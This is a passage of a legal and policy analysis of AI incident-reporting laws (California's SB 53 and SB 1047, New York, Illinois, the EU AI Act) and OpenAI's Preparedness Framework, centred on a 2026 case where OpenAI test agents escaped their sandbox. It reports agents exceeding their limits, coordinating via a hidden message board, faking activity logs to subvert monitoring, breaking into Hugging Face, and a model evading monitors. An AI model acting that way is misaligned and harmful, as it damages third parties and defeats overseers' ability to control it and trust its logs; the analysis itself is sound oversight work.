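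The third item comes closest to an ordinary description of what happened. The Act doesn't define "loss of control", and John Lindsay of OpenAI told legislators in August that the phrase has both technical and legal meanings and that he could not yet classify the incident categorically. Almost anyone else would readily call it a loss of control, but it caused no bodily injury, so it was not reportable under this item either.

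These definitions give strange results in some cases. A developer would have to report an incident in which an escaped model's actions broke one person's arm, but not one in which they destroyed $900 million worth of data and hurt nobody, unless the model had also deceived the developer. The injury requirements came partly from late negotiations. According to the committee's 2025 analysis, amendments made to address opponents' concerns limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". CalMatters reports that Wiener told legislators he had worked on the late amendments with "stakeholders including the administration".

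In control engineering terms, the first three items cover only systems that have already entered the failure set. Only the fourth covers systems that have entered the unsafe set but where nothing terrible has happened yet.

### The hearing of 10 August

On 10 August 2026 two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the emergency office had received any reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He acknowledged that the state's information had come from voluntary disclosures.

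Snow did not go through the four definitions. His answer most likely rested on the requirements that Bauer-Kahan listed in her follow-up question, which included injury or death to 50 people and $1 billion of damage. Earlier in the hearing she had complained that such limits left "gaping holes", because a cyberattack can be very serious without costing a billion dollars.

Nobody at the hearing mentioned the deception item. The background paper that legislators received, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also omits it and describes the duty as covering only death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damages. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports, when the best evidence of deception first appeared.

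### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Developers use such logs to see what an agent has done, so falsifying them looks like a deceptive technique for subverting monitoring. This item does not require an injury.

OpenAI could reply that most of the attack involved no deception. An agent that exploits a software flaw to leave its sandbox defeats a control without deceiving anyone, and the main victim was Hugging Face rather than the developer. Even the faked logs may have been meant to fool the test's automatic scorer, and a court would have to decide whether a scorer counts as part of a developer's "controls or monitoring".

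The Act exempts an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior", and the natural meaning of "this behavior" is deception that subverts the developer's controls. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure hacking ability, not to find out whether agents would falsify their logs, so on this reading the exemption does not apply. Mission Local describes the exemption more broadly, summarising the Act as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", which would exclude the attack because the agents were taking a test.

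On a broader reading, getting around restrictions was part of what the test was meant to elicit, because OpenAI had removed safeguards to see how far its models would go in defeating security measures. This reading is possible but strained, since it would exempt almost anything an agent did during a hacking test, including things the testers had tried to prevent. The exemption is probably meant to spare developers from reporting every experiment in which they deliberately tempt a model to deceive them, and the attack was nothing like such an experiment.

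The requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest condition to assess, because the Act gives no baseline for measuring the increase. A state lawyer could argue that agents able to hide their activity, organise by the hundred and find unknown flaws could also attack a hospital network or a power grid. OpenAI could answer that a few days inside a model-sharing platform fall far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and that the agents were running without the safeguards of its public products. It could add that it never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage, but this argument is weaker because the Act also covers risks from development and internal use.

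The wording therefore supports either conclusion. The argument for reporting is stronger than the argument against it on whether the evaluation exemption applies, but weaker on whether the log-faking itself, rather than the hacking, showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The developer has to make this judgment first, since it decides whether to send a report. It has 15 days from discovering the incident to do so, so if OpenAI found the faked logs only during its August investigation, the deadline would have fallen after the hearing.

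### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that the attack would have been covered "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The table compares the main provisions that bear on his claim.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion |
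| Reportable before anyone is hurt | Autonomous behaviour or a critical failure of controls that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Deception that subverts controls and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Evaluations | No exemption from reporting | Exempt if designed to elicit the deception |
| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation that causes harm | $1 million |

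The agents did things that no user had requested, and OpenAI's controls failed badly, so the attack fits two of SB 1047's descriptions of a safety incident, neither of which requires deception. But the bill also required that the incident be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", which raises much the same dispute as SB 53's deception item. The increase would be easier to show under SB 1047, because the damage threshold was half as high and the whole attack would count as evidence, not only the deceptive part. Wiener is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report the attack under SB 1047, though the bill's text makes this less certain than he suggests.

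A report in July would have changed little. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, so the attorney general would have heard by about 22 July, but OpenAI published its first account of the incident on 21 July. Requiring a report in late May, when an internal team noticed that agents were exchanging messages and had reached the internet, would have made a bigger difference, because the deadline would have passed more than a month before the first break-in. But it is much harder to argue that those early signs alone demonstrably increased the risk of $500 million in damage.

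SB 1047 would also have required a developer, before training a model, to be able to shut it down and to take reasonable care to prevent it from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Further duties, including assessing whether the model could cause critical harm, would have applied before any use that was not exclusively for "training or reasonable evaluation". OpenAI would presumably have called its hacking test a reasonable evaluation, exempt from these further duties. The state could have replied that it was not reasonable to run such a test through a shared service with its own internet connection.

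The bill also required annual independent audits from 2026. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, thinks mandatory audits could have helped prevent incidents of this kind. That is plausible, but an auditor who visited once a year could easily have missed a weakness that OpenAI's own staff did not fully understand.

### Proposals to widen the duty

The emergency office later defended the narrow duty, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An office that received a report of every phishing email sent to an AI company would struggle to notice the important reports. But legislators could avoid that problem without waiting for an injury. They could require developers to report break-ins that their own models carry out, which would cover the Hugging Face attack but not ordinary attacks on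 a developer's payroll system.

OpenAI has proposed something similar. It had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web, the proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

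This proposal would count the attack on Hugging Face as a serious incident regardless of injuries or dollar amounts. That is its most important feature, because SB 53 already covers the risks of development and internal use, and the attack fell below the threshold mainly because it did too little harm. Extending the Act to unfinished models would still close a smaller gap, since a model partway through training may not yet have used 10²⁶ operations. However, the proposal defines a serious incident by its effect on a third party, so an agent's escape from its sandbox to the open internet might not count if it went no further, as happened on 26 May.

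Critics suspect OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the added costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer competitors, but accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier about the burden of regulation on small companies. The objection is somewhat weaker while the Act applies only to developers that can afford to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. Calvin, who has criticised OpenAI's conduct over the bill, welcomed the request because it still surprises policymakers that a model can be dangerous before its release. OpenAI published its proposal with only days left in the legislative session, so a quick amendment was unlikely.

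*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the Act's purpose as producing evidence to inform later laws. In its account, the state trusts companies to manage their risks and disclose what they find, and public bodies check their claims. The report calls SB 53 a first step and recommends that California ensure the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents. If the Act is meant to produce evidence, it is difficult to justify requiring a report only after someone is injured, because near misses are more common than disasters and can provide many of the same lessons. Some of the report's writers and advisers have since joined the emergency office, Anthropic and OpenAI, so its recommendations may have some influence on the people who apply the Act.

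Newsom's office has responded to criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is true of only part of the Act. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine whom the Act regulates. The mandatory review does not cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so the yearly process could bring in many more companies without making any new type of harm reportable. The legislature can amend those two definitions at any time, but nobody has a statutory duty to tell it that they have become outdated.

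### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws that are not yet in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, three days before OpenAI's agents first broke into another company's application.

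All three laws require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that they share their scope, definitions and core obligations, though New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes the Illinois law as closely mirroring the other two. Developers can therefore prepare much the same documents for each state. But to the extent that New York and Illinois have also copied California's definition of a reportable incident, an attack too small to report in California would be too small to report in those states.

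OpenAI supports this convergence and calls it "reverse federalism". States adopt compatible laws that eventually become a national standard. California's choice of threshold matters more under this approach, because a gap in its definitions could end up in federal law.

Illinois may learn about some dangers without an incident report. From 2028, its large developers must hire independent auditors to check their compliance with the law and whether their internal controls work. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each company must publish a summary and a redacted audit report and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. An auditor can examine unmonitored tests or a shared internet connection before any agent has exploited them. Illinois also appears to require incident reports sooner than California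 does. A summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lists a 72-hour deadline, the same as in the bill Newsom vetoed.

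## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: a company interprets its own limits

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide what to promise. OpenAI had published two versions of such a framework before the law existed, the first in December 2023 and the second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. In 2026 two disputes arose over whether OpenAI's models had exceeded limits in the second version, and both depended on the meaning of a few words that OpenAI had written itself.

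### Measuring the model instead of the harm

The framework starts from something close to a failure state, severe harm, which OpenAI defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is at least 40 times as high as SB 53's for casualties and 200 times as high for damage. OpenAI says that it wants the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles smaller harms in other ways. In 2025 it removed persuasion risks from the framework because they did not fit the criteria.

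OpenAI sets capability thresholds so that it can act before a model causes harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. It works out what a model would have to be able to do to cause such harm, and sets the level of ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. The thresholds cover three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level creates an unprecedented danger and needs safeguards even during development.

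In the earlier example of the car and the wall, a capability threshold would be a rule that any car able to exceed a certain speed must have better brakes. An inspector can apply that rule at the factory without knowing which wall the car will meet. This is an advantage for catastrophes because the developer doesn't have to foresee the particular accident. But the rule doesn't account for how far away the wall is. A threshold that measures only capability will rank a strong model in a sealed sandbox as more dangerous than a moderately capable one in a leaky sandbox, even though the weaker model may be closer to disaster.

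The method also favours dangers that are easy to test for. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a task such as a cyberattack over many steps without human direction, did not qualify because OpenAI thought its account of the danger was still too immature. OpenAI placed it in a lower tier of "research categories", with no threshold.

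OpenAI's wording of the two cybersecurity levels refers to zero-day exploits and hardened systems. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one its owners have strengthened against attack.

- **High:** the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do so by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".
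- **Critical:** the model can, without human help, produce working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems", or can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from only a high-level goal.

These are standards in Kaplow's sense, since somebody has to decide what counts as hardened, novel or operationally relevant. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, makes that judgment first. It reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which senior management accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees the decision. The advisory group also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

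*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the new version, found the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high. It objected more strongly to the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which could fit any level of danger because it doesn't specify how much risk may remain. The review also noted that the 2023 version promised audits by independent third parties, whereas the 2025 version promises outside testing only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it.

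### "In conjunction with"

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, describes tests on hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications, and longer attacks on simulated networks. Given 16 attempts at each of the 15 network scenarios, the model succeeded at least once in 12 of them, and its predecessor in eight. OpenAI did not think this proved High capability, partly because nobody was defending the simulated networks, but it could no longer rule out that capability, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

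OpenAI did not apply all of them. For models at this level, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning protection against a model that deceives or sabotages the company while its own staff are using it. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken both SB 53 and its own framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied both charges. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked.

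The disputed phrase, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability," comes from a table with one column describing the risks of High cyber capability and the next listing the safeguards. The phrase appears only in the risk column, where it introduces the danger that a model could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring. The list of safeguards does not mention autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The second column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the column beside it. The only risk there that misalignment safeguards would address is the one that depends on autonomy. The ambiguity also predates February. The critical review had already noted in a footnote that the text was unclear and that these safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy.

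However, the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI limited the protections against misuse in the same list to external deployment, so it could have added a condition about autonomy, but it did not. The framework also gives "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the claims OpenAI can make when it documents that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. Under that approach, OpenAI would have to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in its safeguards report and could not use it as a reason to skip the report.

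Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. Some outside evidence supported the view that the model lacked such autonomy. The security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in one set of multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI's system card describes the results on simulated networks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours.

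OpenAI assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would have been required to have the safeguards under either reading. This mattered because OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only after the fact, would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on these risks.

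The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI had time to do so. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported in December that the company was already preparing for models at this level, eight weeks before GPT-5.3-Codex came out. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework is not a contract, and no court has yet had to decide how to resolve ambiguity in one. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

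### "Of all severity levels"

The July attack on Hugging Face made it much harder to argue that OpenAI's models lacked autonomy, since the agents had worked without direction for days. It also raised the question of whether the models had reached the Critical level. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several specialists thought they had. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, reached the same conclusion on a plain reading. OpenAI did not answer the question and referred to its continuing review.

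Johnston also identified the best argument against this conclusion. The Critical definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. A model might also have to break into the kernel, the core of an operating system, to qualify as Critical.

The phrase could require a model to produce exploits at every level of severity, including the worst, or it could mean that an exploit counts whatever its severity. The first reading is more natural, because OpenAI reserved the Critical level for exceptional abilities and wrote "all" where it could have written "any". The definition also requires exploits in "many" critical systems. The agents used a handful of unknown flaws against a few targets, which does not establish whether they could have done the same to an operating system or a power grid, because an attack shows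 only the abilities that the attacker needed.

But a model also meets the definition of Critical if it can devise and execute novel strategies for attacking hardened targets when given a high-level goal, and the words about severity do not appear in this alternative. OpenAI had given its agents the goal of retrieving flags in a test, and they planned and carried out the attack on Hugging Face without being told to.

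The framework's examples of novel operations are those that use new zero-day flaws or new methods of "command-and-control" (how an attacker directs its software remotely). The agents used zero-day flaws and coordinated through a message board hidden on a service for installing software. In the same passage, OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the systems whose compromise could lead to catastrophe. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

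OpenAI's better reply would be that the targets were not hardened, since the agents had found working credentials exposed on the internet. OpenAI never defined "hardened", and a company that hosts much of the world's open AI software presumably defends itself, but perhaps not the way a bank or an army does. OpenAI could also reply that the threshold concerns what "a model" can do, whereas about 700 agents took part. That reply is weak, because anyone who has a model can run many copies of it, and the framework calls for testing with the best supporting software available. The outside experts had the stronger case on this half of the definition, though not a conclusive one.

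### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI addressed the question only indirectly. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that played no part in the attack. It added that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Sol was one of the two models behind the attack, and the statement included no separate assessment of the other, the research prototype that did most of the damage.

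Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI did less, pausing only the internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

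In OpenAI's defence, it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and the halt is supposed to last only until the company has specified its safeguards, so a company that can do this quickly hardly has to stop. However, in February OpenAI had applied the High safeguards because it could not rule out High capability. If it had used the same rule in August, being unable to rule out Critical capability would have been enough for a halt.

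Larger pauses followed. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) reports that the company had suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It had done something similar to a hardened operating system, going from an ordinary user's rights to full control. These examples partly clarify what "hardened" and "all severity levels" mean, and they set a demanding standard. OpenAI also stated that meeting "either"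 half of the definition is enough, so it could not have answered the experts in July by citing the phrase about severity alone.

Two days later, and four weeks after its first warning, OpenAI released Astra, having decided that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Its evidence included a test based on the Hugging Face attack and run without production safeguards, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. Since the framework sets no maximum for the remaining risk, neither result could settle whether OpenAI should release the model.

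In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI was still rewriting it in August. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September, applying its highest threshold for the first time, it still quoted the 2025 definition.

### A second framework for the regulators

By then OpenAI had another framework. On 28 May 2026 it announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for showing that it complied with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The framework borrows much of its language from SB 53, including "foreseeable and material" risks and the list of crimes that a model might commit on its own. The table compares it with the older Preparedness Framework.

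| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident |
| Highest cyber level | Critical | Tier 3, in almost the same words |
| Response at that level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
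| Models covered | Models for release and major internal agents | Released models, and internal ones for some risks |
| Status under SB 53 | OpenAI's own approach, which may go beyond the law | OpenAI's official framework |

OpenAI had little choice about lowering its threshold for harm, because SB 53 defines the catastrophic risks that a developer's framework must address. The figure in OpenAI's new document covers only deaths, while SB 53 also counts people who are seriously injured. This omission probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI also commits to managing catastrophic risks as the Act defines them.

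The missing promise to halt could matter more. In February the Midas Project could argue that SB 53 had made the Preparedness Framework binding. Since May, OpenAI has named a different document as its framework under the Act, and that document contains no express promise to stop developing a Tier 3 model. If, in August, OpenAI broke the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt, it probably did not break SB 53's duty to follow its framework, although the Act also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the new document, and they have good reason to limit this enforceable text to what the law requires and leave more ambitious promises in the Preparedness Framework.

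### From thresholds back to failure states

After the attack, OpenAI began to add a different kind of limit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI now trains its models in environments with no internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

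"A model in training has reached the internet" describes a state of the world that a control engineer could put in a failure set. To apply a rule against it, OpenAI doesn't have to decide how capable the model is or whether the system it entered was hardened. Such a rule would have stopped the job after the escape of 26 May, assuming that the monitoring noticed it. But the rule covers only the route somebody thought of. A model that caused damage through OpenAI's internal network, or by persuading an employee to run its code, would not trigger it. Capability thresholds are still useful for such cases because they require extra care before anyone knows which route a model will take.

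*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The burden of proof would then fall on the developer, so a lack of evidence about autonomy would count against continuing. However, OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

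### Anthropic and the speed of research

The choice between acting on evidence and acting on a forecast also arises when AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement can be met in two ways. The first is a research agent better than any human scientist. The second is achieving a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks instead of 20, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have advanced about three model generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold.

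Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research that applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Such a threshold leaves time to prepare only if the company forecasts honestly and measures well.

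METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 and found that it understated the acceleration. Using internal data, METR estimated on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The public therefore cannot check METR's opinion on whether Anthropic applied its threshold properly.

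### Can a framework set the standard of care?

In a negligence case, the standard of care is the level of care the law requires of the defendant. A developer would want to show that it met this standard by following its framework, while a plaintiff would want to show that the developer fell short by violating the framework.

A tugboat case is a problem for the developer's argument. In March 1928 the T.J. Hooper and another tug were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply receivers at the time. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that the courts, not the industry, decide what care requires. A receiver was cheap, and Hand observed that "a whole calling may have unduly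 lagged" in adopting new devices.

By this reasoning, a developer that kept every promise in its framework could still have been careless, even if its competitors had promised no more. Monitoring, one of the precautions OpenAI adopted after the attack, adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. Suppose a hacking test uses $1 million of computing and a break-in would cause $20 million of damage. Monitoring would then cost $200,000, and would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a break-in by more than one percentage point. A court that followed Hand would give this comparison far more weight than whether other companies monitored their tests.

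The T.J. Hooper also casts doubt on a clause that OpenAI added in 2025. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than that developer. The rationale is that extra safeguards achieve less once another model already poses a similar danger. That may be true, and it would affect the P in Hand's inequality, but pointing to a competitor's weaker safeguards is close to the tug owner's failed defence.

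Plaintiffs can use a company's framework as evidence in a negligence case. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by reasonable practice. The paper is referring to public standards such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework. American courts generally let a jury consider a company's own rules too, but don't treat a breach as proof of negligence, partly because companies would otherwise avoid setting themselves high standards.

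The Preparedness Framework would also be useful evidence of foreseeability. More than a year before the attack, OpenAI wrote that models with High cyber capability and long-range autonomy might bypass its sandboxes and monitoring. That is close to the middle description of the attack, in which agents escape from a test and break into another company. This makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that nobody there had imagined the escape.

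Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its published framework breaks a statute, so the law goes further than the common law in this respect. A plaintiff might cite the violation to argue negligence, since California presumes negligence when a defendant violates a law designed to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. But the defendant would have written the requirement itself, and a judge may hesitate to let each company set a different legal standard for its own conduct. Johnston described the duty as a low floor that requires a developer to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, change it when necessary and not violate it.

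A developer can reduce its legal exposure under SB 53 by promising less, as OpenAI did when it left the halt out of its official framework. Promising less does not reduce its exposure in a negligence case, because under *The T.J. Hooper* the jury can ask whether a careful company would have halted, even if the developer never promised to.

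## The EU AI Act: systemic risk, serious incidents and the research exemption

OpenAI wrote its second framework for the European Union as well as for California. The EU's AI Act also lets developers set many of their own limits, but gives a public body more power to check them. The legislature defined the harms that matter broadly. A code of practice names risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess, and lets each developer decide how much of each risk is acceptable. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate, request changes and impose fines.

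The agent attacks of 2026 are the first real test of this arrangement. The attack on Hugging Face did too little harm to count under California's SB 53. The EU AI Act sets no minimum for casualties or financial losses, but it may not apply to a model that its developer is still testing.

### What the legislature wrote

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) calls developers "providers" and places extra duties on those whose general-purpose models have "systemic risk". Such a risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from a model to the companies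 that build on it.

These provisions are a standard in Kaplow's sense. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever a more capable model is released.

The legislature added one rule, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also classify other models as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as their training data, test results and reach.

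A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these:

1. A person's death, or serious harm to a person's health.
2. A "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.
3. An infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights.
4. Serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to meet this definition, so the threshold is far lower than SB 53's for a catastrophic risk. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague.

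The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system against its intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The reference to other AI systems comes close to describing agents that draw each other into an attack through a message board. However, the Act relies on this term mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, not for general-purpose models.

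### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission has confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to Mondaq's *New Era of Compliance in the EU for Large General-Purpose AI Models*. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

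| Step | What the Code asks for | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Name the risks | Assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Look for others. | The Code for these four, the provider for the rest |
| Write scenarios | Describe how each risk could lead to harm | The provider |
| Measure | Test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is | The provider, usually with outside evaluators |
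| Set criteria | For each of the four risks, define measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justify them | The provider |
| Judge | Apply the criteria with a safety margin | The provider |
| Proceed or not | Continue developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable | The provider |
| Review | Give the AI Office the framework and a report on the model | The Commission, through its AI Office |

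The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That is fairly close to a failure state, but the provider has to decide how to measure it and choose the threshold. The same model can therefore be treated differently by different providers. For cyber risk, suppose one provider sets a tier at completing 60% of a set of simulated attacks and adds a safety margin of 10 percentage points to each model's score. A model that completes 45% is counted as 55%, which is below the tier. If a second provider uses the same margin but sets the tier at 50%, the model reaches it and needs stronger safeguards. Both providers can be following the Code if each can justify its threshold.

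The requirement for an unreached tier is meant to make providers plan for stronger models. OpenAI's highest official cyber tier closely matches the Critical level that Astra has met, so the company apparently needs to write a higher tier itself.

The Code also goes further than OpenAI's official framework appears to, because signatories agree not to proceed with development while the risks are unacceptable.

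Leaving the criteria to providers is practical because they know far more about their models than the Commission does, and a number set in law in 2024 would probably be useless by now. But Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office then has to enforce definitions it has little power over and cannot easily compare between companies. Lena proposes that providers disclose their choices in a common public format, including what they count as conclusive evidence and when they stop testing, but remain free to make their own. This would make an unusually lenient threshold easier to spot, though the Commission would still have to decide whether it was too lenient.

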